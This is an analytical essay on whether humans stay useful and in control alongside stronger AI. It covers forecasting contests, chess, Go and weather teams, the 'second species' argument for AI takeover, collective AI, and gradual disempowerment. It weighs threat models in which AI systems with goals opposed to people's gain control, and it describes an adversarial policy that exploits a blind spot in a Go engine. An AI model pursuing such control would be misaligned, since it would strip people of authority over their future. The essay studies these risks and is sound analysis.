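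Checking such forecasts is harder than making them, because history cannot be rerun. The institute's solution is to have AI systems forecast games of Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see the effect of that change. The test could show whether a system tends to confuse causes with coincidences, though success would not prove that it understands diplomacy.

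Both people and AI systems have had trouble forecasting AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, that year. They had underestimated AI in earlier years too. These errors may be one mistake counted many times, because AI's abilities tend to rise together. Or the usual method of starting from how often similar things have happened may work badly when a technology is changing this fast. Either problem would also affect forecasts about human control of AI in 2050.

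Long-range forecasts are the least tested. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions only one study of 25-year forecasts, and it covered only human forecasters. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that even proven forecasters are not ideally suited to long-term questions. When Astral Codex Ten asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, set these answers aside because he considered the question outside what the systems are good at. He admitted that this looked bad, and there is no track record to show whether he was right.

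None of this shows that people are better at such questions, since neither people nor AI have a track record on them. In these areas the ministry has less evidence for either replacing its staff or keeping them. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* adds that answering the most valuable questions is more like a research project than the few hours' work behind most public forecasts. That could favour people, who are used to open-ended research, or AI, which can read far more.

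Research has the same difficulty, because its quality is hard to score. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

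This is a good reason not to treat success at coding and mathematics as success at everything. But reviewers also reject many papers written by people, so rejection is a rough measure. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat their tests regularly. The gap exists in 2026 but could close, as the gap in forecasting did.

### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with a machine stronger than themselves. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov later recalled that the match ended 3–3, though he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had removed much of his advantage in calculation.

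The original idea was for the computer to check tactics while the person chose the long-term plan, and it worked better than many expected. *The centaur programmer* (2023) recounts a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament in which people, computers and mixed teams competed together, and mixed teams beat the computers. The winners were two American amateurs who ran several programs at once and whose skill was knowing when to trust each one.

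*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that human-computer teams outperformed both the best people and the best machines in freestyle chess tournaments from 2005 to 2008. The players said they had found things they did better than their program, although it was already superhuman. This synergy lasted at least 11 years after Deep Blue's victory.

It is much less certain when this advantage ended. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) cites Kasparov as still arguing in 2017 that people with programs could beat the strongest program playing alone. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in IVY's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), writes that this stopped being true "a few years ago", but gives no date or tournament. Neither the end of the freestyle results in 2008 nor Kasparov's argument in 2017 proves when the advantage ended.

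Properly dating the end of the teams' advantage would require people, engines and teams to play under the same conditions year after year. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, says that any claim of synergy needs the same comparison. Correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days, offers another clue. Nearly all games at the highest level are now draws, so even a person who occasionally saw something the engine missed would seldom be able to win with it.

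People's work within the teams changed before it became unnecessary. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), Kasparov observed that people moved from setting strategy to a kind of quality control, checking that the computer's moves fitted their plans. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* concludes that the human contribution can shift elsewhere as machines improve rather than vanish. That is true of the freestyle years, but each new role lasts only as long as people do it better than a program would, and even choosing between engines can be automated.

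Shoresh simulated teams that combined Leela, a chess engine trained by playing against itself, with Maia, a program that imitates human moves, to test how much such a team could gain in principle. The teams had high potential for synergy, which suggests that human-style moves can still be useful to a stronger player. A real team would have to recognise the useful moves during the game, which a person much weaker than the engine may be unable to do.

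Meanwhile, computers' lead over people has kept growing. Alexander notes that when computers first overtook the best players, people could win with a one-pawn handicap, while today people need about 2.4 pawns. So in chess, computers matched people at an early stage of their progress, and the human level had no special connection with the limit of good play.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have improved since programs surpassed them, but they have not become useful partners to those programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals made better moves and more often played moves that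 nobody had tried before.

For the ministry, this is a reason to let forecasters study the AI's reasoning, since they may get better by doing so. But the fact that human players have improved doesn't show that people can improve the program's play, and players who learn from a program may also pick up its mistakes.

People helped expose a serious flaw in KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games by exploiting a blind spot, though it otherwise played poorly. One of its methods is to build a large loop of stones around one of KataGo's groups, a threat KataGo tends not to respond to until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

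The search program, rather than Pelrine, found the weakness. People had the idea of looking for one, and could understand and use the result. An average score would not have revealed the flaw, because ordinary opponents almost never play this way. A person watching for this one pattern could therefore have saved KataGo from defeats that its overall strength did not prevent. A person might similarly protect an AI forecaster if a hostile government learned what kind of news reliably misleads it.

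### Weather forecasters and their models

Weather forecasting resembles the ministry's work more closely than board games do, because forecasters give probabilities about an uncertain world and soon learn the outcome. Meteorologists have worked with computer forecasts since the 1950s, and official agencies record how accurate forecasts are.

*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) examined two decades of forecasts from the US government centre that predicts rain nationally. For heavy rain one day ahead, the centre's forecasters improved on the two main American models by 20–40% and on the leading European model by 5–15%. After half a century of computer forecasts, people were still improving on each of these models individually.

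However, the forecasters did not beat the best statistical combination of many model runs, adjusted for known biases and local detail. Their advantage therefore depends on which machine forecast they are compared with. People could improve on a single model partly by comparing it with others and allowing for its usual errors, and a formula can do both. By the early 2010s, combined model runs had matched the forecasters at this part of the job.

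AI weather models, which learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, have made it harder for human forecasters to improve accuracy. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately on average than the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, according to preliminary figures reported by Ars Technica that November. The centre's forecasters consult many models, so the official forecasts came from a human-AI team that did not beat the best AI alone at predicting tracks.

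These results cover one season with 13 named storms, and the best model is easier to identify afterwards than beforehand. A forecaster who had followed a single new model from June would have taken a risk that the averages do not reflect. Besides predicting tracks, forecasters make other judgments, such as whether a warning is worth the evacuation it would cause.

### How long people kept helping

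People improved on the play of the best chess programs for at least a decade after Deep Blue's victory, and on the forecasts of individual weather models for more than half a century. These periods are not directly comparable because the first starts when a machine beat the best human player, and the second when computer forecasts were still crude. The evidence from Go gives no clear figure because it concerns people learning from programs and attacking them, not mixed teams competing against the best program.

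The choice of cases also biases the comparison. Chess and Go get attention because machines won, while tasks that people and computers have shared for decades without a decisive result get much less. These games are also unusually favourable to machines because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every outcome, whereas a forecasting system cannot rerun an election to get more outcomes to learn from.

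The cases suggest that how long people stay useful depends on how fast the machine improves and whether they keep getting information it lacks. Weather forecasters had decades partly because their models improved slowly, gaining roughly one day of useful forecast per decade on a common estimate. AI forecasters of world events went from clearly worse than professionals to nearly as good in about a year. Unless these systems level off soon, the ministry should plan for a shorter period than chess players had. A recruit who starts now may need several years just to build a reliable record.

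## The argument that superior intelligence leads to human subordination

People who fear that humans will become subordinate to AI usually start from the relationship between humans and other animals. The histories of chess and weather forecasting are a different kind of precedent, and they give some idea of how long people stay useful alongside machines that outperform them.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage quoted by a Cato Institute review, the computer scientist Stuart Russell defines the gorilla problem as whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. The name refers to the fact that the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and gorillas now have only as much of a future as humans allow them.

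Since AI research began, people have worried that machines more intelligent than humans would take control. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) cites a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. People would lose this ability if they became subordinate to AI.

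Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls a fuller version the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Combining the two versions gives:

1. Humans control what happens to other animals mainly because humans are more intelligent.
2. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
3. These systems will be autonomous and have large-scale goals that conflict with what people want.
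4. In such a conflict, the more intelligent side gets its way.
5. So, unless people take special measures, AI systems will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo argues only that the conclusion has a significant chance of being true. He is most confident that people will build systems much more intelligent than humans and least confident that those systems will be agents with large-scale goals. He notes that humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive as well as through intelligence. A very intelligent system without a comparable drive might never compete with people.

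The argument's weakest step may be generalizing from humans and gorillas to a rule that the more intelligent side prevails. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them, and that a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but does not control people. Its lead author, Katja Grace, cites estimates in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, which is a useful advantage but hardly control over others.

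These examples show that a small or narrow advantage in intelligence doesn't necessarily bring power, but they are weaker evidence about a large and broad one. An elephant can't form a plan against moths and has no reason to want one, and the most intelligent person is far closer to the average person than either is to a gorilla.

Russell himself rejects a single scale of intelligence, because AI's abilities vary so much between tasks that there will be no single moment when it exceeds human intelligence. The argument is therefore better stated in terms of particular abilities. Ngo's version requires AI to surpass people at the tasks through which humans gain and keep control. Predicting what a rival government will do is probably one of these tasks, but so are persuading allies, inventing weapons and running an economy.

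### Civilisation as the rival

A person alone in a forest with no tools has little power over a gorilla. Humans control the fate of gorillas because of rifles, roads, governments and farming, which no one could have invented alone. So perhaps AI would have to surpass human civilisation, not just a human being, to subordinate humans.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued along these lines in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Crivello quotes Chollet's summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet thinks that a brain is one part of a system that also includes the body, other people and culture, and that human intelligence is mostly stored in civilisation. He also thinks that people's environment currently limits them more than their brains do. If so, a better brain in the same environment would achieve little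 more.

Grace illustrates the point by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average 21st-century American who can order drinks from across the world. Bob is far more powerful, but only because he inherited other people's discoveries and belongs to a society that coordinates millions of people. Barak and Edelman (2022) write in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that economic output has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, although people still have much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors.

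The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues have developed the theory behind this objection. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) compare people in a society to neurons in a brain. People copy useful practices from one another, often without understanding why they work, and new ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas. Over generations, this produces technologies that no individual could recreate in a lifetime. Intelligent explorers have repeatedly failed to survive in unfamiliar places without the local people's accumulated knowledge.

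On this theory, larger and better connected populations should accumulate knowledge faster. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports two of Henrich's examples. Pacific islands with more people had more sophisticated fishing tools, and innovation in Britain rose sharply after 1840, when a simpler postal system let anyone send a letter for a penny. Both patterns could have other causes. Richer fishing grounds could support both more people and more kinds of tool, and Britain was industrialising when it introduced the penny post.

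Experiments give mixed results. In Derex and Boyd (2015), *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, groups built more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Large groups with only partial contact between them did best. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2019 experiment with paper planes, successive participants improved the design only if each saw one earlier plane. Those who saw two or four made no progress, perhaps because they could not remember that much information. The paper also cites a review that disputes a popular example used to support the theory, the loss of technology in Tasmania after it was cut off from mainland Australia. Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools but continued to make more complex things such as canoes.

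So it is uncertain how strongly population size affects innovation, but the objection relies only on the weaker claim that human power depends on accumulated knowledge, which is hard to dispute.

Individual intelligence still matters even if that claim is true. A chimpanzee raised in a city shares much of its keepers' environment but cannot use most of it. In Muthukrishna and Henrich's account, knowledge and brain size grew together, because bigger brains could store more knowledge and better tools provided the food to support bigger brains. Their simulations also suggest that culture is more likely to start accumulating in a species that is already good at learning alone. Derex and Boyd found that participants' own reasoning was important for producing innovations.

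The comparison with gorillas therefore still holds in a modified form. Intelligence gave humans power mainly by letting them build and use a shared stock of knowledge, so a single AI somewhat cleverer than a person would not quickly gain comparable power. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years. John von Neumann, one of the ablest scientists of the century, joined the project, and it still took years. She argues that anyone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons by itself is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

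### Collectives of AI systems

AI systems can also work in groups. A company that can run one capable system can run many copies of it, and a hundred thousand copies would be as large as the Manhattan Project's workforce. If one copy learns something useful, it can write the lesson down for the rest, or the company can train the next version on it. Ngo expects that copying AI systems, and having them learn from one another, will be important in any move from human-level AI to something much more intelligent.

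Grace concedes most of this. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily outdo people at absorbing humanity's recorded knowledge and at coordinating with each other. Her remaining objection is that a person's power also depends on having a job, legal rights, money and other people's trust, which humans may choose not to give AI systems. If owners keep the proceeds from their AI systems' work, the systems may contribute a great deal to society without gaining much power.

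Barak reached a similar view in a 2017 response to Chollet. He agreed that individual intelligence rarely explains why someone changes history, but disagreed that progress must stay gradual. He argued that simulating a larger population of average people at higher speed would accelerate science. He also thought science was already speeding up because each advance, such as a better computer, helps scientists make further ones.

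In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a population a collective superintelligence. He distinguishes it from systems that think like a human but faster, and from systems that think better in some qualitative way. He defines it as a system of many smaller intellects, none of which has to be a genius, whose combined performance across very general areas far exceeds that of any existing intelligence. Existing intelligences include companies, universities and states, so a system that meets this definition also meets the standard set by the collective-brain objection.

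Copies of an AI would need more than large numbers to form such a collective. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that the rate of innovation depends on how many people exchange ideas, how faithfully they pass them on, and how much their ideas vary. AI systems have a large advantage in the first two, because a company can connect millions of copies and transfer a file without error. But their ideas vary less, since language models share many errors and the AI-only groups in the word-guessing game kept trying similar words. A hundred thousand copies could divide up the writing of a large program, but if they all misunderstood its purpose in the same way, adding more copies would not correct the mistake.

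Too much variety can also be harmful. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes how both connection and variety can help or hurt innovation. For example, people with very different ideas may find it harder to understand one another. AI developers can adjust the balance by combining different models or assigning them different roles, which is far easier than changing a society's culture.

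The largest test so far of an unplanned AI society had discouraging results. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and has 1.6 million registered accounts. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed its first months in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* and report that 93.5% of posts received no reply. The data contain more comments than posts, so the comments must have been concentrated on a small share of posts. A few very active agents dominated the discussions.

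To compare Moltbook with human networks, Lu and colleagues scored how equally active the members of each discussion were across the network. A score of 1 means everyone was equally active. Moltbook scored 0.41, compared with 0.52 for Reddit, 0.58 for Stack Overflow and 0.69 for people talking face to face at a conference.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the way agents are connected, not their intelligence, limits what they can do together. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because the choice of model clearly mattered too. They put 22 language models into groups with different structures and found that the equality score hardly varied between models, but the researchers had assigned the groups themselves, so the score had little room to vary. The models' behavior in those groups varied enormously. When they discussed whether to adopt a convention about stating their confidence,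 almost no agents running on one model adopted it, while almost all of those running on another did under the same conditions.

They also simulated how a convention spreads among 100 simple programs. When 5% of the programs followed it at the start, it spread to 91% if programs met in pairs but to only 2% if they met in threes. When 15% followed it at the start, it spread to 97% in groups of three. These results largely reflect the simulation's rule that a program in a group adopted the convention only if a majority of the other members already had.

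Lu and colleagues acknowledge that spreading a convention differs from solving a problem. The agents on Moltbook had no common task, and the platform was not purely a society of AI. About 35% of the agents with profiles had verified accounts that indicate a human operator, and the researchers flagged 66% of active agents as probable fakes or coordinated accounts.

Organised groups of AI systems do much better. Microsoft's diagnosis system gives its agents separate roles, and the ten-bot team in the spring forecasting match did better than its best member. The same is true of people. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". Humans took centuries to develop these institutions, but AI systems may need far less time because their developers can copy designs that already work and test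 new ones quickly.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that civilisation puts humans permanently out of AI's reach, but it fails if it depends on the assumption that connecting enough capable agents will automatically produce a superintelligence. Nobody knows how long it would take to organise the agents well, and the collective-brain objection is most useful as a reason to expect a delay during which people could act.

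### People equipped with AI

Humanity's tools will also include AI. Grace argues that one should compare autonomous AI with people who have the best AI tools of the same period, not with unaided people. An autonomous AI artist built in 2022 would have worked much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist of late 2022, who could use an image generator.

Grace lists three reasons why an autonomous system might still have an advantage. It may be impossible to build an equally capable tool that is not an agent. An agent can also take the final goal into account at every step, whereas a tool handles only its part of the job. Finally, using one's own abilities is smoother than using a tool. Someone good at mental arithmetic uses it constantly while shopping, but anyone making a large investment can take the time to find a calculator. She therefore expects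 the third advantage to matter mostly for quick, minor tasks.

She concludes only that a smaller gap between people with tools and autonomous AI would put less pressure on people to hand over control and make that pressure easier to offset, for instance by subsidising human involvement. She does not claim that people with tools would be better than autonomous AI.

Barak and Edelman distinguish AI with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from AI with long-term goals, such as leading a country. People can judge short-term work on its merits, but nobody can assess a long-term strategy with confidence until its results are known. They accept that someone may build AI with long-term goals. But they argue that to take control, it would have to be much more powerful than people assisted by short-term AI, and they doubt that it would be.

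Their main reason is that events are harder to predict the further ahead they are. A sophisticated weather model forecasts tomorrow more accurately than a simple one, but for a day several months away neither is more accurate than the seasonal average. They expect the same in politics and business, so superior intelligence would give leaders only a small advantage, compared with the large one it gives engineers. A foreign ministry run by people but staffed with AI analysts would then be nearly as effective as one run entirely by AI.

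As evidence, Barak and Edelman use the results of intelligence tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. Yet the company heads earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if raw intelligence were decisive for leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

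This is weak evidence about AI. The averages reflect whom companies and voters choose. They don't show whether intelligence improves leadership, which would require comparing the results of more and less intelligent leaders. Scores are also higher in larger companies, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest. The figures cover only differences between people, whereas the argument about subordination concerns systems far outside the human range.

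Small advantages can also accumulate. Suppose that whenever the two ministries make different decisions, the AI-run ministry is right 54% of the time. Over 101 independent decisions of equal importance, it would be right more often than its rival about 79% of the time, and over 1,001 decisions about 99% of the time. Barak and Edelman's case is therefore stronger for leaders whose success depends on a few large gambles than for organisations that compete through thousands of smaller choices.

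One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that a hostile AI would need to find only one long-range plan that worked. Barak and Edelman would presumably answer that people can prepare for many such plans at once. They suggest using short-term AI to make software provably secure and to monitor other AI systems. Both measures would also protect against human attackers.

They also argue that if a system in training gets feedback only at the end of a sequence of actions, and any step may lead to a dead end, useful feedback becomes exponentially rarer as the sequence gets longer. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, about 60% of ten-step attempts succeed, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do.

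AI's progress on longer tasks makes this obstacle look less serious. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models. METR estimates that it doubles every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, in a little under two years.

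These results count more against Grace's objection than against Barak and Edelman's. A system that completes a day's work unsupervised is closer to an autonomous worker than to a calculator, and people who direct it step by step lose much of its speed. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, which Barak and Edelman would call short-term even if they take many hours. To refute their view, an AI would have to do clearly better than well-equipped people at something like running a company for several years.

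The forecasting contests come somewhat closer to what leaders do, since they cover elections, wars and markets. AI has matched skilled people at these forecasts over periods of months. This undermines any belief that people have a special talent for judging a disorderly world, but it does not contradict Barak and Edelman, who expect people and AI to run into the same limits. Their prediction of diminishing returns will look much weaker if AI pulls far ahead over the next few years, although success at forecasting months ahead would not settle what happens over decades.

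The experiments on human-AI teams are a problem for both versions of the objection, because people who worked with an AI stronger than themselves usually did worse than the AI alone. Chess offers similar evidence. Barak and Edelman themselves remark that no major tournament for teams of people and engines seems to have taken place since the program AlphaZero greatly raised the standard of computer play, presumably because the human partners would be unnecessary. They would reply that chess, unlike politics, rewards calculating many moves ahead.

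### Whether people can add up to a superintelligence

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, briefly rejected Grace's objections. He accepted that narrow systems without large-scale goals can exist but thought they won't matter. He also denied that humans can "stack" into superintelligent corporations. He was responding to Grace's comparison of AI systems with corporations, but his claim applies equally to the hope that enough well-organised people could match a much more intelligent machine.

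Barak and Edelman seem to believe nearly the opposite. They compare people to the cells of a cellular automaton, a grid of simple units that can carry out any computation if the grid is large enough. Once a system passes a certain threshold, they argue, its abilities are limited by its total resources rather than the complexity of each unit. In their view, humanity passed this threshold long ago by inventing language.

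The theorem behind this comparison is about what a system can eventually compute, not how fast. If all eight billion people each did one sum a second, together they would be slower than an ordinary laptop. People also forget, misunderstand each other and spend much of their time coordinating.

How well people can solve a problem together seems to depend on the problem. The Manhattan Project worked because its leaders could divide it into thousands of smaller problems and check the solutions. A single judgment is harder to divide, and because people share errors, adding a million ordinary forecasters to a large crowd would hardly improve the crowd's forecast. Soares's claim is therefore plausible for problems that require one mind to consider many facts together, but much less so for problems that people can split up. He gave no argument about which kind of problem would decide a struggle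 for control.

He did give an example: he thinks ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, show that thinking well enough can lead to great powers. Presumably he meant that nature already contains molecular factories, and that people can't build their own mainly because they don't understand how. Grace agrees that there is probably a lot of room for improvement above the human level, but doubts that there is equally much in every field. Thinking faster would speed up mathematics more than medicine, because a clinical trial takes time however clever its designers are.

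### A mixed society of people and AI

Most of these arguments set AI against humanity. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject this picture in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay published in Science. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city", with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents working together in changing combinations, and they doubt that any single mind will rise above the rest.

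Their first argument is that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living together, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let people pass on knowledge, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy that the accounts helped to run. In their view, AI continues this sequence because language models learn from what people have written to one another.

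In related work with colleagues, they found that individual reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 also produce something like a debate before answering, with different perspectives questioning and correcting each other. Training that rewarded only correct answers increased this behaviour, and encouraging it made the models more accurate. They conclude that if even a single model reasons better by imitating a group, the way to more powerful AI is to build better societies of people and machines.

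Evans and colleagues therefore propose keeping AI under control through institutions similar to courts, which function because judges, lawyers and juries have defined roles, whoever fills them. In these institutions, AI systems with different values and owners would check one another. For example, a labour ministry's AI could look for discrimination in a company's hiring software.

The network scientist Petter Holme admires Evans's work but is unconvinced. In a March 2026 blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he objects that groups can be collectively stupid as well as collectively intelligent. He notes that science yields less and less for each additional unit of effort. He suggests that collective intelligence may have brought humanity to its present knowledge but that collective stupidity now roughly cancels it out, in which case a society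 of AI agents might soon get stuck as well. Holme does not claim to know this, but he wants researchers to find out before anyone builds on the opposite assumption.

Holme also distrusts analogies with human society, because commercial pressure may soon make AI agents very unlike people, and he warns against promises from people with vested interests. Three members of a research team at Google, which sells AI, wrote the Science essay. That is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it does not make the evidence wrong. Holme's doubts about analogies apply equally to the comparison between humans and gorillas.

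A society of many AI systems could still subordinate people. Humans came to dominate gorillas as many competing tribes, companies and states rather than as a single superhuman mind, and most of those groups never thought about gorillas. Evans and colleagues give reasons to expect many AI systems instead of one, but the second-species argument applies in either case.

Much therefore depends on their claim that "humans remain in the loop", which they mostly assume. They support it by saying that agent institutions contain both people and AI, and by citing the American founders' principle that power must check power. That principle is a good reason not to let any one system regulate itself, but it doesn't require people to do the checking. In their own examples, AI systems do it. In one, a court's AI assesses whether another branch's AI meets constitutional standards. They even present human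 regulators using spreadsheets as the ineffective alternative.

The history of earlier leaps in collective intelligence does not support the statement either. People remained part of every leap because nothing else could do the thinking, and AI may now change that. Even then, some participants, such as scribes, had no say in how the system worked.

Human attention is another limit. With a trillion agents, each of the eight billion people alive would have 125 to supervise. Someone who spent eight hours a day supervising them could give each agent less than four minutes. People could still set general rules and examine a sample of decisions, as they do with large bureaucracies, but someone would have to design institutions that enforce those rules. Evans and colleagues recommend designing such institutions but do not show that this will happen.

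### What the experiments can test

The forecasting results bear most directly on the premise that AI will become much more intelligent than humans. They cover only one of the abilities that matter for control, and so far they show AI roughly matching humans rather than far exceeding them. They also answer part of the collective-brain objection, because the bots nearly tied with a team of ten professionals who could confer. AI can therefore match small, well-equipped groups as well as individuals, though this does not show that it can match a whole civilisation.

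The team experiments test whether people with AI tools can keep up with AI working alone. The results give some reason to doubt that they can, especially when people have to decide whether to overrule an AI with better judgment than theirs. But the experiments used short tasks and mostly untrained teams, so they provide little evidence about an organisation that has spent years learning to use AI.

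Neither kind of study tests whether AI systems will have large-scale goals that conflict with people's, the premise in which Ngo had least confidence. A forecasting bot receives a question and returns a probability, and its Brier score would be the same whether or not it had any goals beyond that. The studies also do not test whether the more intelligent side would win a conflict, because they do not involve one. The organisers chose the questions, set the rules and decided what to do with the answers, and they would have kept that authority even if the bots had won every match. People could also lose such authority without a conflict, by gradually handing over decisions to AI systems.

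## Why being useful and being in control are different things

People who gradually hand over decisions to AI systems may end up with no control over those decisions, even if human judgment can still improve an AI's forecasts or diagnoses. A group can also have control over decisions while contributing very little to them.

The foreign ministry's forecasters have epistemic value if their judgments improve on the forecast the ministry already gets from its AI. They have economic value if that improvement is worth more than they cost. They have bargaining power if they can withhold their forecasts and the ministry would offer something to get them. They would have authority if others followed their decisions, but the minister decides what to do about the ceasefire.

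| Group | Epistemic value | Economic value | Bargaining power | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved physicians in ancient Rome | High | High | Low | None |
| Power-station engineers with a strong union | High | High | High | Little |
| Shareholders of a large company | Low | High, through their money | High, if they act together | High, if they act together |
| Voters who do not work | Low on technical questions | Low | Low | High, if they act together |

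Many physicians and scribes in ancient Rome were slaves. Their owners prized what they knew. Skill gave a slave a little bargaining power and could win him better treatment and sometimes freedom, but an owner could still beat or sell a physician who refused to work. Shareholders are in the opposite position. Few of them could run the company they own, yet together they can replace its board, because courts, banks and employees will accept the new one. Voters likewise govern generals and central bankers who know far more about their work than the voters do.

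A group's bargaining power depends on how much others would lose if it stopped contributing, so even very accurate forecasters can have almost none. In the earlier example, the crowd's forecast was worth about a thousandth of the stake on each question, and far less once the AI became more accurate. The ministry would have no reason to concede more than the forecast's value to end a forecasters' strike.

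### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could lose control of their future without any sudden takeover by AI. They call this gradual disempowerment. Unlike most versions of the argument from superior intelligence, it does not require AI systems that seek power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people's interests to some degree.
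2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without people's work and thought.
3. AI will increasingly replace that work and thought.
4. As it does, the systems will have less reason to serve people, and voting and consumer choice will lose influence too.
5. Losses in one area will cause losses in others. For example, those who gain economic power can use it to shape politics and culture.
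6. The result could be a permanent loss of human influence.

The evidence on forecasting and human-AI teams bears on the third step, but it covers only part of what these systems need from people. A government also needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs customers. To block the argument, people would also have to be hard to do without, not just useful. If people improve an AI's forecasts by 1%, a ministry may keep asking them, but it would lose little if they stopped helping.

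Rentier states offer some evidence for the fourth step. Their governments live on income from resources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work, and many are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so institutions built while a government needed its people may survive after that need ends. Norway is an imperfect test, since its people still work and pay taxes.

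The first step is also open to dispute. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 questions of US policy from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. If institutions already neglect most people, there is less for AI to take away. Kulveit and colleagues can accept much of this, because their argument requires only that people now get some benefit they could lose. But if institutions neglect most people, the public is also less likely to be able to correct them once AI makes them worse, and the institutions are less likely to notice the problem and fix it themselves.

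### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or rights may organise against the change, and their resistance could slow or redirect AI adoption. They may also act before the technology arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail can cause it to fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not the AI ever arrives.

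This is a good objection to assuming that present trends will continue. It is a weaker reason to expect people to keep control, because the mechanisms Jedlička lists, including countermobilisation and people's attachment to technologies, can work in either direction. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so resistance has the best chance if it starts before AI replaces the workers. But a slow loss of influence may give people no obvious moment to start.

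The economist Tyler Cowen has a different reason for doubt. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, he asks when humans were ever in control. With or without AI, a single person has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against them. But people hardly ever collude in this way against anyone except extreme criminals. Cowen sees no good argument that AI systems would collude against people either, especially across the US-China border, and he expects checks and balances to last.

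Cowen is right that ordinary people are safe without being individually powerful. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require collusion. When tractors replaced horses, each farmer independently stopped buying horses. Competition among employers protects a worker from a bad employer only if several employers want the worker. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote, so the question is whether those protections would last.

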